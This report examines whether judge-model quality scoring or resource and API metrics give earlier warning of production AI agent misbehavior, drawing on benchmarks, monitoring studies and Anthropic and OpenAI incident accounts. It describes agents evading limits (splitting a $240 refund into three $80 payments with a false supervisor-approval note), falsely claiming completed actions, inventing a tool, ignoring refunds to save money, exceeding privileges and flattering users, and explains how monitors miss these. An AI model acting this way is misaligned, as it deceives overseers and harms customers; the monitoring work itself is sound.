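# Continuous quality scoring of production AI agents as an early warning of misbehavior

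## Production agents, judge models and early warning

A production agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for real users by calling tools, which are functions that let it search a database, send an email or move money. A company that runs thousands of these tasks a day cannot read through them all, so some companies use a second model, called the judge, to grade the agent's work against written criteria. A drop in the grades triggers an alert. Operators already track measures such as response times, error counts and the cost of running the model. Judge scoring adds to that cost, and it is worth using as a warning system only if it reveals problems that the other measures miss or show later. The main concern is misbehavior, in which an agent acts against its instructions or permissions, or misleads the people it works for.

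### An example session

An online shop might let its support agent refund up to $100 without asking a human. A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the returns policy and confirms that the grinder is eligible. It then refunds $64 and tells the customer. A session is all of this work, from the first request to the last action. To test judges in *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with much the same tools.

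The stored record of a session is its trace. In this session, it holds the customer's message, five tool calls with their inputs (an order number, an amount), whatever each tool returned, and the final reply. Some traces also include the model's written reasoning between steps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for such records, also has fields for the conversation's identifier, the model's name, the type of any error, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Recording the messages is opt-in. If a company doesn't turn it on, its traces include token counts but almost no text for a judge model to read.

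Suppose the order in this session has two lines, the grinder at $64 and a pack of filters at $12, and the agent misreads it and refunds the filters instead of the grinder. The customer gets the wrong amount, though the agent was allowed to refund either item. This is a quality failure, meaning work that is wrong, incomplete or unhelpful but doesn't break a rule or exceed the agent's permissions.

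In another session, a customer wants $240 back for an espresso machine. That is over the limit, so the agent should pass the case to a human. Instead, it issues three refunds of $80 and falsely writes in the case notes that a supervisor approved them. This misbehavior looks like excellent service because the customer is delighted, the reply is polite and every tool call succeeds. A judge that grades for helpfulness may well score this session above an honest one in which the customer had to wait for a human.

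The payment system might not stop any of this. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline support, enforces some policy rules with hard checks in the tools and leaves others to the agent, much as real companies do. Mohammadi's refund tool will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility. A hard check that caps each refund at $100 would still allow three payments of $80.

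τ-bench counts a session as a success if the database ends up in the right state and the replies contain the required facts. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined such successes for three agents, using GPT-5 to compare each transcript with the policy. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the agent and the domain, hid a violation, such as a broken policy rule or a false claim to have taken an action. All three agents had perfect scores for tone. The range overstates misbehavior in the strict sense, because the same checks also disqualified sessions for quality failures, in which the agent left a question unanswered or ignored a preference.

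Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run vending machines in real offices, divides its monitoring into capabilities and misbehavior. False statements could belong to either category, and the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) acknowledges that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. The agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders, and most of the time they apologized and corrected themselves when challenged. But one agent, running on GPT-5, invented a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and, when staff accused it of lying, supplied the tool's name and a list of its inputs. A trace can show that a statement was false, since the calls that would support it are missing, but it rarely shows why the agent made the statement. Any count of misbehavior therefore depends partly on how readily the reviewer treats false statements as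 honest mistakes.

### Two families of signal

Resource and API metrics measure a running service's latency, traffic, error codes, load, token use and cost. Software collects them for every request at almost no expense, without judging the quality of the work. A quality score is a judge's grade for one session, or the average or pass rate over many. A scoring system captures traces, selects some of them, has the judge grade those against a rubric (the written criteria and scale) and compares the results with an alarm threshold. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for these grades and for usage counts.

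The two families often appear side by side. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows how to test a refund agent. The rubric covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had fetched. A few lines of code check that the refund was at most $100. The test also tracks turns, tool calls, tokens and response times.

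With that rubric the espresso-machine session could pass. If the rubric also included the question "did the agent's refunds in this session exceed its limit in total?", the same judge would have reason to fail the same trace. So the claim that quality scores warn of misbehavior can mean two things. It can mean that agents' general work gets worse before or while they misbehave, in which case a rubric about clarity and correctness would be enough. It can also mean that a judge finds misbehavior when its rubric includes a check for it. The second claim is easier to believe, and evidence for it lends little support to the first.

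Misbehavior can also improve resource metrics such as token use and cost, which operators want to keep low. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that in a simulated vending contest run by Andon Labs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, as there was no clear penalty. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

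### Why outcomes come late or never

An alternative to both families is to check how each session turned out. Benchmarks can do this because their designers write down the right answer beforehand. Yao and colleagues compared the final database with an annotated goal, and reworked each simulated customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. Live sessions have no annotated goal, and Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth among the drawbacks of production monitoring. It also describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. Human grading is slow and expensive. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives rough figures of over $1,000 and several days per thousand outputs, compared with $10 to $50 and a few hours for a judge model.

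Complaints arrive selectively, too. The customer who got $12 for a $64 grinder may write back, but the one who got $240 will not, and the shop learns of it when somebody reconciles the accounts. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied a third case, in which the agent says it has completed a refund but the database has no record of one. Such false successes made up 45% of all failures in simulated airline support and 47% in simulated retail support, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Most real customers of a refund desk cannot check, so they leave believing that the matter is closed, and nobody looks until the damage has built up.

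### Recall, precision and false positives

Because a judge's scores replace the missing outcomes, its error rates matter, and three of them recur throughout the subject. The table takes the rates Mohammadi measured for one judge and applies them to 10,000 hypothetical sessions, 5% of them faulty. That judge, a mid-sized open model, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
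|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sessions | 307 | 193 | 500 |
| Sound sessions | 3,135 | 6,365 | 9,500 |
| All sessions | 3,442 | 6,558 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 307 of the 500 real failures, a recall of 61%. It also wrongly flags 3,135 of the 9,500 sound sessions, a false-positive rate of 33%. Of its 3,442 flags, 307 are real failures, a precision of 9%. Someone who reads every flagged session would read about eleven for each failure they find.

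Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. In Mohammadi's test set, three quarters of the sessions were faulty, and the same judge's flags were right 85% of the time. The judge did not change between the two figures, so precision measured on a test set with many failures doesn't show how precise a judge will be on live traffic. Recall can also mislead. A smaller model in the same study reached 99% recall by flagging 397 of the 400 sessions, including every sound one.

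When Mohammadi showed the mid-sized model the whole trace and told it to check each step, its recall rose to 86% and it flagged none of the 100 sound sessions. But 100 sessions are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of sessions were faulty, precision would drop to 55%.

### What makes a warning early

Suppose an update to the underlying model changes the shop's agent. This can happen without any action by the shop, because providers sometimes change models without announcing a new version, as Commey notes. From that day, 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily sessions end in an unauthorized refund of $240, and the shop loses $4,800 a day. The accounts department finds the discrepancy after 30 days, by which time the shop has lost $144,000.

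That discovery is a lagging indicator, meaning a measurement that changes only after the harm. The daily refund total is a concurrent indicator, because it rises as the money leaves. A leading indicator changes before the harm, early enough for someone to act. For example, sessions where the agent drafts a split refund and then drops the idea might become more common in the week before the first bad payment.

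Whether a measurement leads or lags depends on the harm. A judge's low grade for a finished session comes after the agent has paid out $240, but it may come weeks before the total loss reaches $144,000. An alarm on the second day would limit the loss to about $9,600 and come 28 days before the accounts department noticed the problem.

Being first is not enough, though, because anyone can make an alarm fire sooner by making it more sensitive. If the shop's judge grades from 1 to 5, an alarm set at an average of 4.5 will go off before one set at 4.0, and it will also go off on many days when nothing is wrong. The same holds for an alarm on token use. A fair test therefore has three parts. A signal counts as a better early warning than its rival only if:

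1. both signals raise the same number of false alarms;
2. it fires sooner, or catches more of the real failures;
3. it does so soon enough for someone to act.

To compare the two alarms, a team would tune both on quiet weeks until each gives, say, one false alarm a month, and then run both over the same incidents. Published comparisons seldom do both steps. Advani comes close on the second, comparing judges with simple classifiers that count words or tool calls. When both flagged the same share of sessions, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. However, the classifiers were trained on sessions with known outcomes, an advantage few companies could copy, and Advani counted the failures each method caught without measuring when it caught them.

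The third part depends on people as much as on the signal. If the shop needs four hours to withdraw the agent's refund permission, a judge that warns five minutes before the token alarm helps very little.

### One bad session or a worsening trend

*Evaluation types*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists two uses for judge scoring: tracking quality over time and investigating individual sessions with low scores. AWS gives 10% as an example of the share of sessions to score. At that rate, about nine in ten bad sessions go unscored. That is far too many if the aim is to catch every bad session, but it may be harmless if the aim is to notice a general decline in the agent's quality.

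A trend alarm can also miss rare misbehavior. Suppose the shop uses the judge from the table to score 200 sessions a day, and 1% of sessions turn into unauthorized refunds. The share of sessions flagged rises from 33.0% to about 33.3%, but chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about three points, so a chart of averages would not reveal the change. One reliable flag on one of those refunds could lead a human reviewer to the whole pattern on the first day. Averages are more useful for detecting a slow decline, in which replies get a little vaguer each month but no single session looks alarming. Only the average reveals such a decline, and only if the judge's own standards have not shifted.

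Timing is the harder problem within a single session, because the monitors in Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* typically run every ten minutes and a refund takes seconds. Such scoring can limit how often a bad refund recurs, but stopping the first one requires a check before the agent's decision takes effect. Andon Labs had such a check on outgoing email, and a human reviewer held back a message in which a vending-machine agent asked MIT about licensing its language-processing algorithms.

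Sessions that last for days leave more time for early warning, because a judge model can read them while they are still running. Andon Labs does this with oversight models that run in parallel with the agents and report in real time. To save money, these models read only a short, overlapping window of recent messages, and they often cannot verify whether what an agent tells a customer is true. A reasoning model is meant to compensate by reviewing much longer stretches of the history, but it runs only periodically, after the fact.

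## What resource and API metrics show, and what they miss

Operators of web services settled on a small set of measurements long before anyone deployed AI agents, and agents run on the same kind of servers. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), recommends four signals for any service that people use:

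- latency, the time a request takes;
- traffic, the demand on the service, such as requests per second;
- errors, the share of requests that fail;
- saturation, how full the service is, for example in memory or disk space.

Averages of these metrics can mislead. Failed requests often return quickly, so a wave of failures can make average latency look better, which is why Google tracks the latency of failures separately. A service that averages 100 milliseconds may still take five seconds on 1% of its requests. Slow requests matter more for agents because one session makes many requests. If each session makes twenty requests, and each request has a 1% chance of being slow, about 18% of sessions will include at least one slow request.

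Some resource and API metrics give early warning, but of overload rather than agent misbehavior. Latency often rises before a service runs out of capacity, and the response time of the slowest 1% of requests, measured over a minute, can be a very early sign. Software can also predict the hour at which a disk will be full.

### Alerting on what users feel

A crimped network cable or an overloaded processor can make a website slow. Google calls the slowness a symptom and the cable a cause, and advises teams to put much more effort into catching symptoms. One alert on slow responses covers both causes, along with any that nobody has thought of. The advice also protects engineers, who can react with urgency only a few times a day and start to skim or ignore alerts, including real ones, when they get too many. Google therefore says nobody should get a call at night just because "something seems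 a bit weird", except in security audits of narrowly defined components.

Under this policy, a symptom alert goes off only after users are affected, and Google concedes that tests of a service's outward behavior do little to catch problems that are about to happen. The delay annoys a few visitors when a web page is slow, but a misbehaving refund agent pays out money in the meantime, so a shop might reasonably accept more false alarms to get an earlier warning.

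Google's definition of an error is broader than many dashboards suggest, because it includes responses that carry a success code but the wrong content. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, can count explicit failures, but only end-to-end tests catch wrong content. These tests send a request whose correct answer is known and check the response. Live sessions have no known answer, so a judge's low grade is a rough estimate of the same kind of error. Seen this way, judge scoring fills a gap in the third signal, errors, without changing the other three.

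### Tokens, retries and tool calls

An agent can make thirty successful requests and still fail at its task, so operators also count tokens, cost, retries and tool calls per session. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly complete list of 16 measurements extracted from each trace, including the tokens in each model call and in total, the time per call and overall, the number of steps, and the number of different agents and tools involved. Counting retries separately is useful because retries hide errors. If a payment service fails twice and works on the third attempt, the refund goes through and only the retry count shows that the service is having problems.

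These metrics cover every session and can trigger an alarm while a session is still running. Even elaborate monitoring of this kind takes little compute. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that needs less than a millisecond per step, including the time to prepare its inputs, and makes no model call. A persuasive description by the agent of its own work can mislead a judge, which has to read it, but doesn't change a count of tool calls.

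### Four failures and the metrics that move

If the shop's order database returns an incomplete record, the agent may look up the same order again and again. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops like this without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Endless loops are the easiest failure to detect with resource metrics, because tool calls, tokens, cost and session length all rise together.

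How quickly an alarm catches a looping agent depends on what it measures. If the shop's agent makes about 12,000 model calls a day, a session that loops for 300 calls adds 2.5% to the daily total, too little to notice on a chart. A limit on calls per session would stop it within minutes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of injected faults and counts three calls to the same tool with the same input as a sign of a loop. An alarm with that rule could fire on the third call, seconds after the loop began. In Dubey's tests, a similar cut-off ended looping runs at 10 steps instead of 30. Even stopping at the third call would be late if each call issues a refund, because the second refund already costs money.

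A broken tool is nearly as easy to detect, as long as it fails openly. If the payment service returns an error, the error count rises on the first call. Slowness is harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues delayed a tool's response by about 15 seconds, the call typically took 15 seconds longer. When they delayed a message between two agents by the same amount, the measured difference ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the receiving agent's own working time varies. An alarm on latency between agents therefore needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms.

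An error can also disappear before it reaches the dashboard. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a request failed with an HTTP 400 error, and a logging mistake put the error text where the next model expected research notes. That model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. In another, the agent saved notes in a file that the surrounding software treated as a control file, and for 13 hours every reply reached the user empty, even though every component worked as designed. A count of empty replies would have exposed the problem, so metrics miss some failures because nobody thought to collect the right ones.

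The failures in Wu's study stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of them. The 70% figure comes from a single system with one operator. Wu included only incidents in which the automated indicators had shown no problem, so the study cannot show how often such indicators catch failures.

Resource metrics may not change at all when an agent gives a fluent wrong answer. When the shop's agent refunds the $12 filters instead of the $64 grinder, it calls the same five tools as in the correct session, uses about as many tokens, takes about as long and gets no errors. Either amount is a common refund at the shop. The first sign of trouble is a second message from the customer, if there is one. Failures that evade the usual checks do not seem to be rare. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures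 in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, or about one trace in six, though the tasks were all security-related and may not resemble customer service.

Unauthorized calls that succeed matter most for misbehavior. When the agent splits a $240 refund into three payments of $80, every payment succeeds. Error counts are a poor guide to such calls because the system records a blocked attempt as an error and an attempt that gets through as a success. In one of Google's examples of a symptom and its cause, anyone can read private content because a software update dropped the access rules and allowed every request. That service would probably return fewer errors than before the update.

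Zhang and colleagues tested a similar fault, in which a guardrail (a check meant to block certain requests) recorded a pass for a request that broke the policy. The trace contains the evidence, but only someone who knows the policy can recognize it. The language models they tested hardly ever identified this fault, even when given a fault-free run for comparison.

A metric designed to catch the violation does much better. If the shop adds up the refunds in each session, the total passes $100 at the second $80 payment, and an alarm can go off before the third. Computing that sum takes as little time and compute as counting tokens. But somebody has to foresee the violation and write the rule, and an agent can break its instructions in ways that no sum would detect, such as by writing the false note about a supervisor's approval.

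### How much telemetry alone detects

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how many failures software can find from telemetry, the measurements and records that a running system produces. Pathak and colleagues report the strongest results. They collected traces from two systems, and a classifier trained on labeled traces separated normal runs from anomalous ones with 98% accuracy for a stock-market assistant and 95% for a research and writing assistant.

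The labels explain much of the classifier's success. A run counted as anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once, recorded an error or left the path that experts had laid out. Counts of tools and steps influenced the classifier most, so it had learned to recover a definition based largely on those same counts. Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the final answer among the silent failures, but nobody graded the answers. The classifier also missed some short detours that had no loop or error and looked like normal runs.

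*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because its labels record whether the agent completed its task. Its score is the chance that a method ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On 376 coding runs, a model that used only run size and event counts scored 0.79 a quarter of the way through. On 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, the same approach scored 0.62. No monitoring method tested on the customer-service runs, including those that analyzed how steps depended on each other, reached 0.70, the level the researchers had set for a useful warning.

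The good result for coding has two limitations. Failed coding runs were shorter than successful ones, so an alarm on high token use, the natural way to catch a loop, would have tended to flag the successful runs. The measurement was also taken a quarter of the way through each run, a point nobody can identify while the run is in progress. A quarter of a short run is itself short, so the measurement depends on the run's final length. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading these figures as alarm times.

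Dubey's monitor is closer to something a company could deploy. It learns only from healthy runs, and Dubey set its alarm to trigger on about 5% of healthy runs. It uses more information than resource metrics provide, combining latency, output length, errors and tool names with a crude numerical fingerprint of the output text. Most of the agents ran on small open models. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the share of failures it detected depended heavily on the type of failure.

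| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| Agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Agent receives the wrong document | 0–20% |

The same pattern appeared on ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs that other researchers had labeled. The monitor detected 51% of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. The 51% rate is higher than one might expect for a type of misbehavior, possibly because agents that exceed their permissions often act unusually in other ways too, but it is still far too low to rely on.

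The monitor also had little time to build up evidence in another outside collection, where 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake. It detected 5% of the failures there.

False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents running one model and applied it to agents running another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. Recalibrating on the new model fixed this, but it requires runs known to be healthy. The shop would have none just after a provider changed a model without notice, when it most needs the alarm. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an attack detector built on OpenTelemetry traces that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data. At that rate, the shop's 2,000 daily sessions would produce more than 1,300 false alarms.

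Even a correct alarm gives little information about what went wrong. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built traces in which an agent picks the wrong record, a tool updates that record without any error, and a final check finds the mismatch. They showed five leading language models only metadata, such as the names, order and status of the steps. The models detected the failures almost perfectly but identified the step where the mistake began in at most 0.5% of cases. Detection was easy because the metadata showed the failed final check. The shop has no such check after a refund, so the trace of a wrong refund ends in success. Zhang and colleagues gave models fuller traces and asked which of ten faults had occurred. The best model was right 24.8% of the time.

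Dubey also tried a judge, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts drawn from the collected runs. It detected 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had changed its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted data had entered the agent's context (the text it works from), while the monitor caught every case of that second type. This was one small test, but it suggests that a company that replaced its metrics with a judge would miss some failures the metrics catch.

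Plain code did better than the monitor on tasks that end in a number. Dubey wrote a check that recomputes the total an agent states from the tool results it received. The check caught 60% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 sound runs, while the monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the sound runs. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every call the task required, raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Without further changes, the two checks caught 93% of the failures in 120 new runs, again with no false alarms. The shop's refund total is a check of the same kind. These checks don't help with a vague reply or a misleading explanation, because there is no number to recompute.

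### Three incidents in which answers got worse

In experiments, researchers can introduce a failure and record when each signal changes. Real incidents rarely come with such records, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published unusually detailed accounts of three episodes in which their models or products got worse. The accounts show which signal people noticed and acted on, but none includes charts of latency or error rates, so readers can't tell what the service dashboards showed at the time.

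Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs overlapped.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A bug sends 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs |
| Early August | Users begin to report worse answers |
| August 25–26 | Two more bugs arrive; one of them can put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies |
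| August 29 | A routine change in load balancing sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2–4 | Anthropic rolls back the character bug and deploys a fix for the routing |
| September 16 | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own platforms |

Users reported the problem first, but Anthropic could not initially tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic fixed the routing bug 30 days after it appeared. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's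 load-balancing change.

Whether live scoring would have caught the fault faster depends on how the scores were grouped. Suppose, for illustration, that the wrong servers raised the share of poor answers from 10% to 30%. Averaged over all Sonnet 4 requests, the share would have risen from 10% to 10.16% on August 5, too small a change for almost any alarm, and to 13.2% in the worst hour of August 31. Scores grouped by type of server could have shown the full difference from the first day. Because the fault was in the infrastructure, a much simpler metric, a count of ordinary requests arriving at the long-input servers, could also have shown it from the first day. That count might have revealed the fault sooner than either users or a judge, but Anthropic does not mention whether it kept one.

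Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on production systems. About six months later, its coding agent, Claude Code, got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces those symptoms to three changes the company had made.

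| In effect (2026) | Change | Purpose | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 – April 7 | Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | Shorter waits | Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| March 26 – April 10 | Software deletes old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
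| April 16 – April 20 | An instruction limits the length of replies | Less verbose output | Worse code |

All three changes aimed to improve something that resource metrics measure. In Anthropic's tests before the first change, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much lower latency on most tasks. An operator who watched only latency would have called the change a success. In this case, the quality tests detected the loss before the release, but Anthropic judged it acceptable until users said it wasn't.

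The second change is the best example in these incidents of a resource signal that may have given an early warning. To save money, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a conversation for the next request. The bug kept removing reasoning from the conversation, so the stored copies no longer matched and the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported that their usage limits were running out faster than expected. If so, the rate of failed matches should have risen soon after March 26, but the company doesn't say whether anyone noticed. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the bug hard for its staff to reproduce, and finding the root cause took more than a week.

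The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. After complaints about quality, Anthropic removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. So a quality measurement could detect the damage, but the ones the company had been using did not.

Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the reported problems at first. Anthropic's account does not mention the continuous production evaluations it had promised in 2025. They may have been running during those weeks and missed the decline, or they may not have been running on Claude Code at all. The most relevant of Anthropic's new commitments is that more staff will use the exact version that the public gets. It also plans to run a broader set of tests on changes that might reduce intelligence, and then release them gradually.

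The last incident is closer to misbehavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage such sycophancy. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed within days and describes what each kind of test had shown before the release.

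The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the good evaluation and trial results, despite the testers' concerns.

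The company started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The earliest warning came from the expert testers, before the update reached the general public. Users' ratings were favorable, and they may have contributed to the problem, because the update had added them to the model's training signals. A judge that graded replies on how satisfied the user seemed would probably have approved too. The testers' impression would not have met Google's standard for waking an engineer, because it was little more than a sense that something was weird. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release on that kind of evidence, even when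 the metrics look good.

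## What earlier machine-learning monitoring found about warning signals

Companies ran predictive models for years before they ran agents, and they often couldn't tell straight away whether those models' answers were right either. When a bank's model predicts that a borrower will repay a loan, the bank finds out months or years later whether the prediction was correct. Engineers call the actual outcome a label. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed engineers who look after such models. One said that feedback was always at least two weeks late and sometimes never came. Another worked at a company that hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day by hand.

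Until the true labels are available, operators monitor substitutes, such as statistics about the incoming cases, the model's confidence in its answers, or how often several models disagree. A judge's quality score is a newer substitute. The weaknesses of the older ones are better understood because researchers have tested them against known outcomes, mostly on image classifiers and forecasting models.

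### Input drift and concept drift

Input drift means that the cases reaching a model change, such as when the average age of the patients rises. Concept drift means that the right answer for a given case changes, such as when a hospital revises its rules on which features of a scan indicate disease. Both examples come from *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists.

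Suppose a model reads scans with 95% accuracy for patients of any age. If the share of patients over 60 rises from 20% to 50%, a test that compares ages will raise an alarm, although accuracy is still 95%. If the model were only 80% accurate for patients over 60 and 95% accurate for the rest, the same change would cut its overall accuracy from 92% to 87.5%, and the alarm would be useful. The test would give the same result in both cases because it uses only the patients' ages.

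If the patients stay the same but new rules reverse the diagnosis for one scan in ten, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to about 86%. A test of the inputs cannot detect this drop, because the scans have not changed.

The online shop's refund agent faces both kinds of drift. More customers ask about late parcels in December, which may not affect the quality of the agent's work. If the shop cuts its return window from 60 days to 30, approving a refund on day 45 becomes an error, even though the customers' messages read the same as before.

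### Real changes that did no harm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting input drift. They altered two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. Most of the methods reduced each image to a few numbers and tested whether those numbers differed between the old and new images. The best method overall used the probability that the image classifier gave to each possible answer. It detected 19% of the changes when given 10 images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 64% of the changes that affected every image, but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten.

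Even a correct detection was weak evidence of harm. In one test, a classifier learned to recognize 100 objects from photographs covering half of each object's full rotation, and was then given photographs from the other half. The drift tests flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a harmless difference between the official training and test images of the digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right.

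Rabanser and colleagues therefore also picked out the new images that looked least like the old ones, obtained true labels for those, and checked whether the classifier got them wrong. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. A company running an agent could similarly have people grade the most unusual sessions first.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should be based on harm from the start. Their method tracks a model's error rate on labeled cases and raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. The method is a sequential test, so its limit on false alarms holds however often a team checks the result. In one trial, they trained a network on clean images of digits, set the tolerance at 10 percentage points, and then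 blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits sideways. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In another trial, which used photographs with three densities of fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

People's intuition about which changes matter was therefore unreliable, and so were tests that look for any change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that false alarms from such tests lead teams to retrain models that were working well. But Podkopaev and Ramdas's method cannot raise an alarm until labels arrive. If the shop learns about wrong refunds only when it reconciles its accounts after 30 days, the method starts 30 days late.

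Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to detect harmful changes without waiting for labels. Their monitor generates many slightly different versions of a model's predictions and measures how far the most divergent version departs from the main one. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is much higher than it was on normal data. They tested it on a large set of hospital records, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018, and its accuracy hardly changed in the following years, although the data did. Over that period, the monitor raised few alarms, and fewer false ones than the usual drift tests. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance fell and every method raised an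 alarm.

The monitor was less dependable with little data. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, where the model did get worse, it detected the problem in 38% of trials with 10 patients and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between runs. On images of lymph nodes, its detection rate was 99% with 50 cases.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A drift test can at most detect that something has changed, but an operator wants to know how accurate the model is now. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of a set of labeled cases. The method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 82% of next month's unlabeled cases exceed that level, it estimates that accuracy has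 dropped to 82%.

This simple rule worked well on many datasets. When researchers corrupted images or collected them in a new way, the estimates were typically within about six percentage points of the true value, and often within three. The errors were much larger when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of a class, as when a model trained on some breeds of dog is tested on others. On four such collections, the better version of the method was wrong by 7 to 18 points on average. A company that saw an estimate of 82% would need to know what kind of change had occurred to judge whether to trust it.

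Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of change, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, because the correct answers for the same inputs can change (concept drift). If two hospitals have identical scans and models but one hospital has changed its diagnostic rules, a method that uses only the scans and the model's output must give both hospitals the same estimate, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Every successful method relies on an assumption, stated or not, about what has stayed the same.

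### Models that fail after a long good run

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how the error of forecasting models changes with time since training. They tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, giving 128 combinations. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and used it to make predictions a random number of days later. They divided its error at that age by its error just after training, so a result of 2 meant the error had doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the combinations.

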